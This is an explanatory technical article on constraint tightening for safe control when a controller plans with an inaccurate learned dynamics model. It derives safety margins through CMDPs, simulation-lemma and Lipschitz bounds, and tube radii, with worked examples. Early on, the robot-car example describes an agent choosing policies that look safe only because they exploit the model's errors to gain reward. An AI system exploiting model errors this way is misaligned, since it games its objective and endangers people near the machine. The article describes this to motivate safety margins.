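# Constraint tightening for safe control with an inaccurate learned dynamics model

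## What is constraint tightening, and what does it guarantee?

Constraint tightening is a control engineering technique for keeping a system within safety limits when its controller plans with an imperfect model. The designer bounds the effect of the model's error, subtracts that bound from the safety limit, and accepts only plans that stay within the stricter limit in the model. Control theorists were using the idea by 2001 for systems under bounded disturbances. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience how to collect reward, have since applied it to agents that learn their model from data.

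A dynamics model is a function that predicts the next state of a system from the current state and action. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. With a dynamics model, an agent can try thousands of policies in simulation and run only the best one on the real machine, which saves time and wear on the machine. However, the policy that performs best in the model may not perform best on the real machine.

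Suppose a small robot car has to stop before a wall. All its data come from a clean floor, where it needs 1.0 metre to stop, so its learned model predicts 1.0 metre everywhere. But the real floor has a dusty patch near the wall, where the car needs 1.3 metres. A policy that brakes 1.1 metres from the wall is therefore safe in the model but hits the real wall every time. Braking later is faster, so a search for speed favours policies that look safe only because of the model's error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this among the limitations of model-based reinforcement learning, since an agent can exploit the model's errors to collect high reward, with potentially catastrophic results.

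### The argument in three lines

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the agent maximises reward while its expected total cost stays below a threshold. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that runs in episodes of T steps. At step t the system is in state x_t, the policy π picks an action a_t, and the next state is

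f*(x_t, a_t) + w_t

where f* is the true dynamics, which the agent does not know, and w_t is random noise. Each step also carries a safety cost c(x_t, a_t), which is never negative. (For a remote-controlled race car in their experiments, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with an obstacle.) The cost return J_c(π, f*) is the expected sum of these costs over an episode. Put a learned model f in place of f* and the same definition gives J_c(π, f), which the agent can estimate by simulation. Safety means J_c(π, f*) ≤ d, for a threshold d that the designer sets.

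So the agent can estimate one number and needs a promise about another. A safety margin Δ connects them:

1. The error bound: |J_c(π, f*) − J_c(π, f)| ≤ Δ.
2. The tightened constraint: J_c(π, f) ≤ d − Δ.
3. Therefore J_c(π, f*) ≤ J_c(π, f) + Δ ≤ (d − Δ) + Δ = d.

Vignola and colleagues end their safety proof with this argument, but they draw many candidate models instead of one. At least one of these is probably close to f*, and since nobody knows which, they impose the tightened constraint on all of them.

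Suppose d = 10 and Δ = 2, so the tightened threshold is 8. A policy with a modelled cost of 7.5 passes, and its true cost is at most 9.5. A policy with a modelled cost of 8.5 fails, although it meets the original threshold in the model. Its true cost could be anywhere from 6.5 to 10.5, so it may well be safe, but the agent rejects it because that cost could exceed 10. Rejection under a tightened constraint is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous, and every unit of margin excludes some safe policies.

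Almost all the difficulty is in the first line, because the bound has to hold for the policy that the agent selects using the model. Suppose Δ = 2 were only the typical gap between modelled and true cost across policies. An agent that searches many policies for high reward at low modelled cost will tend to choose one where the model understates the cost by more than is typical, as the robot car did. The usual remedy is to bound the model error, meaning the distance between the predicted next state and the mean next state under f*, by a single number ζ for every state and action. This bound covers every policy, including the one the agent selects. The value of Δ then follows from ζ, the episode length and the largest possible cost.

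For the guarantee to be useful, some policy must also satisfy the tightened constraint. If Δ exceeds d, none can, because costs are never negative. Vignola and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least one policy meets a tightened threshold under every dynamics their prior knowledge allows. Most of the field needs some form of safe initial policy like this. That is demanding, because the designer must know how to run the machine safely before it has learned anything.

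In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, Vignola and colleagues compared their method with a version that had no margin and imposed the constraint only on the model's mean prediction. The version without the margin broke the constraint in both tasks.

### Small errors, and two sorts of ignorance

How far an error in one prediction spreads into later ones depends on how quickly the dynamics drive neighbouring states apart. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant. A function g is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for any two inputs x and y,

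|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

so that its outputs differ by at most L times the difference between its inputs. The function g(x) = 1.5x has L = 1.5: two states 0.1 apart end up 0.15 apart after one step. For g(x) = x² the constant is 10 if x stays between 0 and 5, and no constant works on the whole number line, since the curve keeps getting steeper. Some physical systems have no Lipschitz constant at all. A ball that lands a millimetre inside the edge of a table stays on it, and one that lands a millimetre outside falls to the floor.

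If L = 1.5 and the first prediction is off by 0.1, the second can be off by 0.15 even if the model makes no new error. Old errors shrink with each step when L is below 1 and can grow geometrically when it is above 1. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that local errors alter later predictions most when the imagined trajectory leaves the region covered by the training data. The model is also likely to be least accurate outside that region.

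An agent may fail to predict the next state for two reasons, and a safety margin deals with only one of them. Process noise, the w_t above, is randomness in the true dynamics that more data can't remove. Wind gusts are process noise, so even with a perfectly correct model of a gusty day, an agent can't predict where the drone will be in ten seconds. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about f* itself due to limited data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Uncertainty about the friction of the dusty patch is epistemic, and one careful drive across the patch would resolve it.

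For expected-cost constraints, Δ has to cover only the error in f, because J_c(π, f*) and J_c(π, f) both average over the process noise. This works only if the agent assumes the correct noise distribution. Vignola and colleagues assume independent Gaussian noise with the same variance at every step. A machine with occasional violent jolts would violate that assumption even if f had no error.

Treating epistemic uncertainty as if it were noise can make a planner underestimate how wrong its predictions may be. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that carries a payload of unknown mass. The mass stays fixed for the whole episode, so the errors it causes are correlated from one step to the next. If a planner draws a new random mass at each step, the errors partly cancel and it underestimates the uncertainty. Lew and colleagues make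 much the same criticism of an earlier method, which replaced the unknown parameters with a random process whose increments are independent.

The designer instead wants a calibrated uncertainty set, a set of possible dynamics that contains f* with at least a stated probability. A policy that is safe for every member of the set is safe for f* whenever the set contains f*. The set's calibration matters more than its size. *Towards Safe World Models* describes miscalibration as reported confidence that no longer matches the frequency or size of the prediction errors, especially where data are thin.

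### What "safe with high probability" can mean

Papers in this area attach the phrase to at least three different promises. Write X for the set of allowed states and p for a tolerated probability of failure:

- Expected cost: J_c(π, f*) ≤ d, perhaps with high probability over what the agent happened to learn.
- Safety at each step: for every t separately, P(x_t ∈ X) ≥ 1 − p.
- Joint safety: P(x_t ∈ X for all t) ≥ 1 − p.

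The requirement in the last two that the state lie in X is a state-wise constraint when it applies to every state on the trajectory. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) notes that some authors call this a peak constraint. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes constraints that must hold at every time step as the strictest kind and expected cumulative constraints as the most common.

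An expected-cost constraint limits only the average cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can therefore satisfy the constraint and still take isolated unsafe actions. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, object that violations under such a constraint can be arbitrarily large and frequent. That seems slightly too strong when costs are never negative, because the threshold then limits size times frequency. With a threshold of d = 10, a policy may incur a cost of 10 in every episode, or nothing in 99 episodes and 1,000 in the hundredth, but it can't incur 1,000 every time. The substance of their objection still holds, since the hundredth episode may be one in which the robot hits a person.

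A high probability of safety at each step does not guarantee a high probability of safety over a whole episode. Suppose each of 100 steps is safe with probability 0.99. If failures at different steps are independent, the whole episode is safe with probability 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37. If no two failures occur in the same episode, every episode contains one, and the probability is 0. It stays at 0.99 only if the failures at every step occur in the same episodes. Lew and colleagues note that this is a particular problem when the length of the task isn't known beforehand, so they require joint safety, a given probability that every step is safe. Koller and colleagues also require joint safety, and their definition gives a probability that does not depend on how long the system runs. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, also define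 safety jointly over all times, and describe constraint satisfaction in expectation as less strict.

Lew and colleagues explain that commonly used statistical models assign some probability, however small, to outcomes of any size. Under such a model, every policy has some chance of failure, so requiring p = 0 would rule out all policies.

The three-line argument for expected cost also applies to state-wise constraints. The designer shrinks the constraint set X by a bound on how far the real state can stray from the predicted one, and keeps the predicted trajectory inside the smaller set. The sequence of regions around the prediction that contains the real trajectory is called a tube.

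### What δ covers

Joint or not, each of these promises usually comes with a second probability that has nothing to do with gusts of wind. The error bound comes from a finite amount of data, and the data may mislead. Let δ be the probability that the bound fails. (Many papers write δ for the tolerated failure rate p as well, which is one reason why readers mix them up.)

Vignola and colleagues' theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning and of drawing the candidate models. The factor of two accounts for two possible failures. The data may give confidence intervals that miss f*, or none of the candidate models may come close to f*. If neither happens, the expected-cost constraint holds in every training episode and for the final policy. The theorem does not guarantee that a fraction 1 − 2δ of the episodes will be safe, and it does not cap the cost of any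 particular episode.

A smaller δ also doesn't protect against false assumptions. To get their error bound, Vignola and colleagues assume that the gap between f* and a prior guess has limited complexity, measured by its RKHS norm, and that the designer knows an upper bound B on that norm. If the true norm is larger than B, the calculation still produces a nominal 95 per cent interval, but the theorem no longer guarantees that confidence level. Setting δ to 0.001 widens the interval somewhat, which may happen to help, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Some assumption of this type is unavoidable. Koller and colleagues say that nobody can give reliable confidence intervals for arbitrary unknown functions. A system that has behaved smoothly at every point so far may behave very differently at the next one.

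So "95 per cent safe" is better read as meaning that if the assumptions about smoothness, noise and the bound B hold, the error bound fails with probability at most 0.05. δ does not account for the chance that those assumptions are wrong, which is for engineers who know the machine to judge.

### From expected cost to the chance of an accident

An expected-cost constraint can deliver a bound on the probability of an unsafe episode, provided that the designer picks the cost with this in mind. Charge 1 for each unsafe step and 0 for each safe one. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode, so that J_c(π, f*) is the expected value of N. An episode is unsafe exactly when N ≥ 1. Since N is at least 1 in every unsafe episode and never below 0 in the others,

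P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = J_c(π, f*)

This is Markov's inequality. If the expected cost is at most 0.01, an episode is unsafe with probability at most 0.01.

That figure assumes that the error bound holds. Suppose the bound fails with probability at most δ = 0.05. The probability that it holds and the episode is still unsafe is at most 0.01, so the total probability of an unsafe episode is at most 0.06. Most of that comes from δ, so a designer who wants to lower the total should improve the error bound before requiring a lower expected cost.

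The two parts also add up differently over repeated episodes. The 0.01 applies to each episode separately. The 0.05 applies once, to the risk that the learned bound is wrong, but if it is wrong, the policy may be unsafe in every episode. Over 100 episodes, the probability of at least one unsafe episode is at most 0.05 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.05, which is no guarantee because it exceeds 1. To keep the total at 0.06 over 100 episodes, the expected cost per episode would have to be at most 0.0001.

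Several groups have used this conversion. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets up a cumulative constraint of this kind and shows that any policy satisfying it is safe with the required probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a small constant from the cost of every step so that the threshold becomes zero. It also analyzes the effect of discounting, which multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1. Discounting gives late accidents too little weight, so the guarantee falls short by an amount of order p·T·(1 − γ). This shortfall disappears as γ approaches 1, and a stricter threshold removes it entirely.

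The same work stresses that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a policy enters the unsafe region in one episode out of 200 and then spends 100 steps there. Its probability of an unsafe episode is only 0.005, but its expected cost is 0.5, fifty times the threshold of 0.01, so it violates the constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) avoids this discrepancy by treating the unsafe region as impossible to leave and counting the cost once, on entry. Without discounting, the expected cost then equals the probability of an unsafe episode. This treatment suits a walking robot that has fallen over, but not a room that is briefly too warm.

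The conversion also makes constraint tightening harder, because the margin must be smaller than the threshold d. A margin of 2 was tolerable when d was 10, but when d is 0.01, the designer must be able to bound the error in the expected number of unsafe steps to less than 0.01. Few learned models are that accurate outside the region where they have plenty of data.

### From disturbances to learned models

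The idea developed in model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans over a finite horizon at each step, applies only the first action and then plans again. A disturbance can push the system slightly off the plan, into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. Chisci and colleagues (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, addressed this problem for linear systems under disturbances of limited size. They added "constraint restrictions" to the planning problem and proved that if the planner has a solution at the start, the real system satisfies the original constraints for every disturbance within the limit.

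A year later, Limón Marruedo, Álamo and Camacho extended this to nonlinear systems in *Input-to-state stable MPC for constrained discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2002), computing the state constraints from a given bound on the uncertainty. A later chapter by Raimondo, Limon and colleagues, in *Robust Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems*, restates the central lemma, which uses the model's Lipschitz constant to bound the distance between the predicted and real states. The chapter also explains that the "disturbance" can be the difference between the true dynamics and the model at the current state and action, rather than an external effect such as wind or vibration. This matters a great deal for later work because, if that difference has a known bound, every theorem about bounded disturbances also applies to an inaccurate model.

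Raimondo and colleagues report that planning with tightened constraints takes hardly more computation than planning with no allowance for error, whereas optimising directly against the worst disturbance takes far more. But they acknowledge that the tightened constraints can be very conservative.

None of this involved learning. The bound was fixed in advance, and the controller never became less cautious. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, let the controller learn, but did not use the learned model to enforce the constraints. Their controller uses a fixed linear model with a known error bound to determine which actions are safe, and a second model, which improves with data, to choose the safe action that performs best. A poor learned model therefore hurts performance without compromising safety. They also separated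 the models to avoid tightening the constraints further. If the designer knows only that the learned correction lies in some set, the corrected model has a larger worst-case error than the linear one, and using it to enforce the constraints would require more tightening.

That reasoning applies only when the learned model has no error bound. Koller and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with each prediction, to the error in their prior model of the dynamics, and used its confidence intervals in the safety constraints. The safety margin could then vary across states and shrink as the system gathered data. The method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) follows the same principle. It executes only policies that are safe for every dynamics model in the current uncertainty set, and plans towards states where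 new data would shrink that set.

Vignola and colleagues returned to the CMDP, where they applied the subtraction to a single threshold instead of a set of allowed states. This leaves the designer with only one margin to calculate, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only expected cost. They leave state-wise safety for general policies to future work.

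## How does model error become a margin on expected cost?

The margin Δ has to cover the effect of model error on the expected cost of a whole episode, which a bound ζ on the error of one prediction does not directly limit. If the model is wrong by a millimetre at step 3, the predicted state at step 4 is wrong too, so the policy may choose a different action there, and the effects continue to the end of the episode.

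Suppose the designer already has ζ, for instance from a Gaussian process fitted to data. The two standard ways to turn ζ into Δ start from the same identity. One relies on noise in the dynamics, and the other on costs that change smoothly with the state.

### Replacing the model one step at a time

For a fixed policy π, let V_t(x) be the expected sum of costs from step t to the end of the episode if the system is in state x at step t, follows π and moves according to the model f.

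Now imagine a hybrid episode in which the true dynamics f* produce the first k transitions and the model f produces the rest. For k = 0 its expected cost is J_c(π, f), and for k = T it is J_c(π, f*). Raising k by one changes a single transition. Before that transition both hybrids follow f*, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities. After it both follow f, so V_{k+1} is the expected cost of everything that remains. The expected cost therefore changes by the difference between V_{k+1} after one step of the true dynamics and V_{k+1} after one step of the model, both taken from the same state with the same action. Adding up these changes from k = 0 to k = T − 1 gives

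J_c(π, f*) − J_c(π, f) = E* Σ_t [ V_{t+1}(f*(x_t, a_t) + w_t) − V_{t+1}(f(x_t, a_t) + w_t) ]

where E* averages over trajectories of the true dynamics. This is a telescoping identity, because the intermediate hybrids cancel. Reinforcement learning researchers use the name "simulation lemma" for the bounds that follow from it.

For example, suppose an episode has four steps, with three transitions between them. The expected cost is 6.0 if the model produces every transition, 6.5 if the first is real, 7.5 if the first two are real and 7.3 if all three are. The gap of 1.3 between the all-model and all-real costs is the sum of the changes from making each transition real in turn, 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.2.

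The identity is exact however bad the model is. It is useful because it doesn't require tracking how far the real and predicted trajectories drift apart. Each term compares two next states reached from the same starting point, and V_{t+1} accounts for whatever happens later. The roles can also be swapped, so that the trajectories come from the model f and the future cost from the true dynamics f*.

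### When noise hides the error

Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w in every coordinate of the state. From a given state and action, the true next state is then Gaussian with mean f*(x_t, a_t), and the model's next state is Gaussian with mean f(x_t, a_t) and the same standard deviation. If the means are close together compared with σ_w, the two distributions overlap almost completely. We can then draw the two next states jointly so that they are usually the same point and therefore have the same future cost. When the points differ, their future costs differ by at most T·C_max, where C_max is the largest cost of a single step.

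The inequality they use comes from Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*. If the centres are a distance e apart, the step contributes at most

T · C_max · min(e/σ_w, 1)

to the gap. (The published proof has a factor-of-two slip in an exponent. It does no harm here, because a direct calculation for bounded costs gives an even smaller bound, about 0.4·e/σ_w in place of e/σ_w.)

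Vignola and colleagues apply ζ to each coordinate separately. With d_x coordinates, the straight-line error e is therefore at most ζ·√d_x. Summing over T steps gives the margin:

Δ = ζ · √d_x · T² · C_max / σ_w

T appears twice because a longer episode contains more wrong predictions and each one has more remaining cost to affect. C_max converts the result into units of cost. The ratio ζ·√d_x/σ_w is the model error relative to the noise, so a one-millimetre error matters less on a machine that shakes by ten centimetres than on a machine that shakes by one centimetre.

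The margin grows quickly with T because of the T² factor. Let T = 50, C_max = 1, d_x = 4 and σ_w = 0.1, with the state measured in metres. No episode can then cost more than 50.

- With ζ = 0.001, or one millimetre, Δ = 0.001 × 2 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 50. That is the largest cost possible, so the bound is useless.
- With ζ = 0.0001, Δ = 5. A designer with a threshold of 10 could work with this, although it uses up half the threshold.

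To get the margin of 2 from the earlier example with d = 10, the model would have to be accurate to 0.04 millimetres in every coordinate, for every state and action. For the earlier constraint on accidents, with d = 0.01, ζ would have to be below 0.0000002, or a fifth of a micrometre. Longer episodes make this harder still, because doubling T to 100 quadruples Δ but only doubles the largest possible cost.

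Tighter arithmetic removes some of this margin. At step t only T − 1 − t steps remain, so T(T − 1)/2 can replace T², which lowers the useless margin of 50 to 24.5. Using 0.4·e/σ_w as well lowers it to 9.8. Kakade and colleagues' own bound replaces T·C_max in the formula above with the root mean square of the episode's total cost, so a policy that rarely incurs costs needs less margin. If that root mean square were 5 instead of 50, the margin would fall from 50 to 5. But the root mean square has to be computed under the true dynamics, which the designer doesn't know.

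### The finite-state version

The overlap argument doesn't depend on distances between states, so it also works for a system with finitely many states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the original simulation lemma, which was for such systems, to Kearns and Singh (2002). Suppose that at every step the model assigns at most a fraction η of the probability to the wrong next states, and that costs lie between 0 and 1. The classic argument then bounds the gap by η·T(T − 1)/2. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, this lets the model misplace a fresh η of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead, which is still at least (1 − η)^t after t steps, and obtain

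gap ≤ T − (1 − (1 − η)^T)/η

They also construct a pair of two-state systems whose gap equals the discounted form of this bound, so nobody can improve on that form without further assumptions. For η = 0.02 and T = 50, the classic bound is 24.5 and theirs is about 18. The proof carries over to continuous states if integrals replace the sums. In the example with a model accurate to a millimetre (ζ = 0.001), e/σ_w is also 0.02, so a margin of about 18 would be enough instead of the 50 given by the simple formula, and the factor of 0.4 brings it to just under 9.

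### Why less noise means a larger margin

The formula has σ_w in the denominator, so the margin grows as the machine becomes more predictable. With σ_w = 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the model with ζ = 0.0001 needs a margin of 50. This looks like a mistake, because a more predictable machine should be easier to control safely.

This happens because the overlap argument assumes nothing about how the cost depends on the state. If noise scatters the ball at the table's edge by ten centimetres, moving the aim by two millimetres changes the probability that it falls off by at most 0.8 percentage points. Without noise, the same two millimetres can change that probability from 0 to 1. Each distribution is then concentrated on a single point, and two such distributions don't overlap unless the points coincide, however close they are. The overlap bound therefore has to allow for a sudden jump in cost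 at any state, and only noise limits how much such a jump can change the expected cost when the aim moves slightly.

A larger σ_w gives a smaller margin, so overstating the noise, as engineers often do to be safe, makes the controller less cautious here. A designer who enters 0.1 when the true value is 0.05 halves Δ and loses the guarantee.

The noise also stops errors from compounding. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses the same inequality to compare two policies instead of two models. If the policies' actions differ by at most h, the centre of the next-state distribution moves by at most L_f·h, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Each step then adds a term T·C_max·min(L_f·h/σ_w, 1) to the bound. Each term of the telescoping sum involves only one changed transition, so L_f appears to the first power rather than to a power that grows with the number of steps.

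### When nearby states have similar futures

On many machines, a small change in state changes what follows only slightly. For example, a car that starts a millimetre further left will usually arrive about a millimetre further left, at about the same cost. If this holds everywhere, the designer does not need the noise.

The argument needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are that takes account of distance. The Wasserstein distance between distributions P and Q is

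D_W(P, Q) = the smallest possible average of |X − Y|

over all ways of drawing X from P and Y from Q jointly. If the distributions are piles of sand, D_W is the shortest average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. Two points a millimetre apart have no overlap, but their Wasserstein distance is one millimetre. If the true dynamics and the model have the same additive noise, D_W is exactly the model error e, since one can add the same w_t to both predictions.

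The bound appears in *SPiDR*, by As, Qu and colleagues (2025), a work on training policies in a simulator for use on real robots. It concerns discounted costs, so J_c now stands for the expected sum of γ^t·c(x_t, a_t) over an unlimited number of steps. Let V*(x) be the discounted future cost from state x under the true dynamics, and suppose that V* is Lipschitz with constant L_C. Pair each possible next state in the model with one in reality. Each pair contributes at most L_C times its distance, so the average of V* changes by at most L_C·D_W. Adding this up over all steps, with the weight γ^(t+1) for the transition at step t, gives

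|J_c(π, f*) − J_c(π, f)| ≤ γ·L_C/(1 − γ) · E_f[D_W]

where E_f averages D_W over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with weight (1 − γ)γ^t at step t. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, which is 50 for γ = 0.98. If all the designer has is ζ, then D_W is at most ζ·√d_x everywhere and

Δ = γ · L_C · √d_x · ζ / (1 − γ)

σ_w has dropped out. Both L_C and D_W have to use the same notion of distance. As and colleagues state L_C for the sum of the coordinate differences but define D_W by the straight-line distance, and converting between the two can cost another factor of √d_x.

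They also illustrate the margin with an example in which a tiny mismatch breaks a constraint. A system starts at position 0, moves to position 1 or position 2 and stays there forever. Position 1 brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and position 2 brings neither. Let γ = 0.98. In the model, action A leads to position 1 with probability 0.51 and action B with probability 0.50. In reality, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. Since reaching position 1 has a total discounted cost of 49, A has a modelled cost of 24.99 and a true cost of 25.48. With a threshold of 24.99, the agent picks A for its higher reward and violates the constraint.

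Here the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 at the start, because a hundredth of the probability has to move by one unit, and zero afterwards. The constant L_C is 50, the difference in future cost between positions 1 and 2. The start has weight 0.02 in the average, so the margin is 49 × 50 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.49, exactly the true gap. The tightened threshold of 24.50 rules out A and just admits B, whose true cost is 24.99. If the designer had assumed an error of 0.01 in every state, the margin would have been 24.5 and neither action would have passed.

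### Where L_C comes from, and when it is infinite

Take two copies of the real system whose states are a small distance apart, and give them the same noise. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with the policy in control, so that the distance grows by a factor of at most L per step. Let ℓ be the Lipschitz constant of the cost per step. After t steps the costs differ by at most ℓ·L^t times the initial distance. Summing with the discount gives

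L_C ≤ ℓ · (1 + γL + (γL)² + …) = ℓ/(1 − γL)

provided that γL is below 1. If γL is 1 or more, the sum diverges and this argument gives no bound.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for random policies, with L = L_s + L_π·L_a. Here L_s and L_a measure how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the action, and L_π measures how strongly the policy depends on the state. A policy that responds sharply to small changes in the state therefore has a larger L_C.

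This sum can greatly overestimate L when the policy uses feedback. Consider a system whose next state is 1.1x + a, with the policy a = −0.5x. Together they give a next state of 0.6x, so the distance between any two states shrinks at every step and L is 0.6. The split formula ignores the opposite signs of the two effects and gives 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. For γ = 0.98, L = 0.6 gives L_C ≤ 2.4ℓ, but L = 1.6 gives no bound. Where possible, a designer should bound L for the system and the policy together.

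*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) derives the corresponding constant for optimal value functions over a finite horizon of T steps, ℓ·(1 − (γL)^T)/(1 − γL). Because the sum has finitely many terms, the constant is finite even when γL exceeds 1, but it then grows exponentially with T. The table gives the resulting margins for ζ = 0.001, d_x = 4 and ℓ = 1. In both settings the largest possible total cost is 50.

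| L | L_C for γ = 0.98 | Δ for γ = 0.98 | Δ for 50 steps, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 1.02 | 2,500 | 245 | 3.5 |
| 1.1 | no bound | no bound | 22 |
| 1.5 | no bound | no bound | 5.1 million |

When the system pulls neighbouring states together, the Lipschitz margin is less than 1, compared with the 50 that the simple overlap formula gave for the same model. But if the distance between neighbouring states grows by half at every step, the Lipschitz margin is far too large to be useful.

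The future cost may still have a finite Lipschitz constant when γL ≥ 1, because the condition γL < 1 is sufficient but not necessary. A bounded state space also limits how far two trajectories can separate. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) uses this limit to show that the future cost stays continuous in a weaker sense than Lipschitz continuity. For small distances, its change is roughly proportional to the distance raised to the power ln(1/γ)/ln L, which is about 0.21 for γ = 0.98 and L = 1.1. A margin built on this would shrink only about fourfold if the model became a thousand times more accurate.

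In other cases L_C is actually infinite. The cost that counts unsafe steps, used earlier to bound the probability of an accident, jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so V* jumps there too. The designer can replace the jump with a ramp that starts before the boundary, which may overstate the cost without ever understating it. But if the ramp is ten centimetres wide, ℓ is 10 per metre, and every margin in the table grows tenfold.

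Abrupt policies cause the same problem. If a car passes an obstacle on the left when it starts on one side of a line and on the right when it starts on the other, two neighbouring states can have very different future costs. *DeepMDP* (2019) has a formula like the one above that needs no condition on the policy, but it covers only the optimal policy, and the paper notes that a more general theory was still lacking. This helps little with safety costs, because a policy that is optimal for reward can still have a safety cost that jumps between neighbouring states. As et al. assume that one finite L_C holds for every stationary policy. This is a strong assumption, because those policies include ones that switch as abruptly as the car's.

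### Choosing between the two bounds

At each step, both bounds multiply the model error by a constant, which is L_C in the Lipschitz bound and T·C_max/σ_w in the overlap bound. The overlap constant is 500 in the numerical example. In effect, averaging over the noise smooths out any jumps in the future cost and leaves a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 500. So if the designer can show that the future cost changes by less than 500 per metre, the Lipschitz bound gives a smaller margin than the simple overlap formula. If the assumptions behind both bounds hold, the designer may use the smaller margin.

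The two bounds make very different assumptions. The overlap bound allows discontinuous costs, policies and dynamics, but it requires Gaussian noise of known size. The Lipschitz bound works for any noise distribution, and D_W also accounts for error in the model's noise. For example, if the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one dimension and the model uses 0.1, this mismatch adds at most about 0.08 to D_W. However, the Lipschitz bound requires L_C, which depends on the real system. As and colleagues acknowledge that neither L_C nor D_W is known in advance, and that estimating them takes data from the real system. Their algorithm therefore uses a penalty computed from simulators, with a weight that has to be tuned.

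The overlap margin always grows with T², but the growth of the Lipschitz margin depends on L. The Lipschitz margin grows in proportion to the horizon when L is below 1, with the square of the horizon when L equals 1, and exponentially in a finite-horizon problem when L is above 1. Vignola and colleagues say they assume Gaussian noise to avoid this exponential growth. Assuming Lipschitz costs, dynamics and policies instead would allow a wider class of noise, but the amount of data their method needs would then grow exponentially with the horizon.

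The bounds also differ in where the designer may average the error. This matters when the model's accuracy varies, as with the robot car, whose model is accurate on the clean floor and poor on the dusty patch. Suppose the straight-line error is 0.002 on the patch and 0.0001 elsewhere, and a policy spends 2 of its 50 steps on the patch. The errors add up to 0.0088, so the overlap margin is 500 × 0.0088 = 4.4. Assuming the worst error at every step would give a margin of 50.

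Those 2 steps could be steps in the model or in reality. The overlap bound holds either way, because T·C_max limits the future cost under any dynamics, and Vignola and colleagues prove both versions. The designer can therefore count the steps in simulation. The bound still holds if the real car drifts onto the patch when the simulated one does not, because a real trajectory can only leave the simulated one through an error at a state that both have reached, and the sum already includes that error at its full possible cost.

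Averaging the Lipschitz bound over the model's trajectories, as in *SPiDR*, requires the Lipschitz constant of the real system's future cost. Swapping the model and the real system in the telescoping identity replaces that constant with the model's, which the designer can study in simulation, but the average is then over real trajectories, which aren't available before the policy runs. A uniform bound ζ on the error makes the average unnecessary in either case. The designer can then use the model's constant and never needs L_C for the real system, but the margin has to assume the worst error at every step.

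## How does model error become a margin on every state along a trajectory?

Unlike a constraint on expected cost, a state-wise constraint does not let harmless episodes offset a collision. If the robot car must never touch the wall, the margin at each step of a plan has to cover the largest possible distance between the predicted and real states at that step.

### How far the real state can stray

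Let z_k be the state that the model predicts for step k and x_k the real state at that step, with the same planned actions in both:

z_(k+1) = f(z_k, a_k)
x_(k+1) = f*(x_k, a_k) + w_k

Write e_k for the distance |x_k − z_k|. To see how it grows, compare both next states with a third one, f(x_k, a_k), which is what the model would have predicted from the real state:

e_(k+1) ≤ |f*(x_k, a_k) + w_k − f(x_k, a_k)| + |f(x_k, a_k) − f(z_k, a_k)|

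The first term is the new error at this step, made up of model error and noise. Let ε be a bound on it. The second term is the old error after it has passed through the model, and it is at most L·e_k if L is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the state. Therefore

e_(k+1) ≤ L·e_k + ε

The agent measures its current state, so e_0 = 0. Applying the inequality k times gives

e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

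Balls of this radius around the predicted states form a tube that contains the real trajectory.

Suppose the allowed states are those with h(x) ≤ 0, and h has Lipschitz constant L_h. Then h(x_k) ≤ h(z_k) + L_h·e_k, so the real state is allowed whenever h(z_k) ≤ −L_h·e_k. The margin at step k is therefore L_h times the tube radius e_k. For a wall two metres ahead, h(x) is the car's position minus 2 and L_h is 1, so the predicted car has to stay at least one tube radius away from the wall. The table gives that radius in metres for ε = 0.01.

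| L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.061 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 66 |

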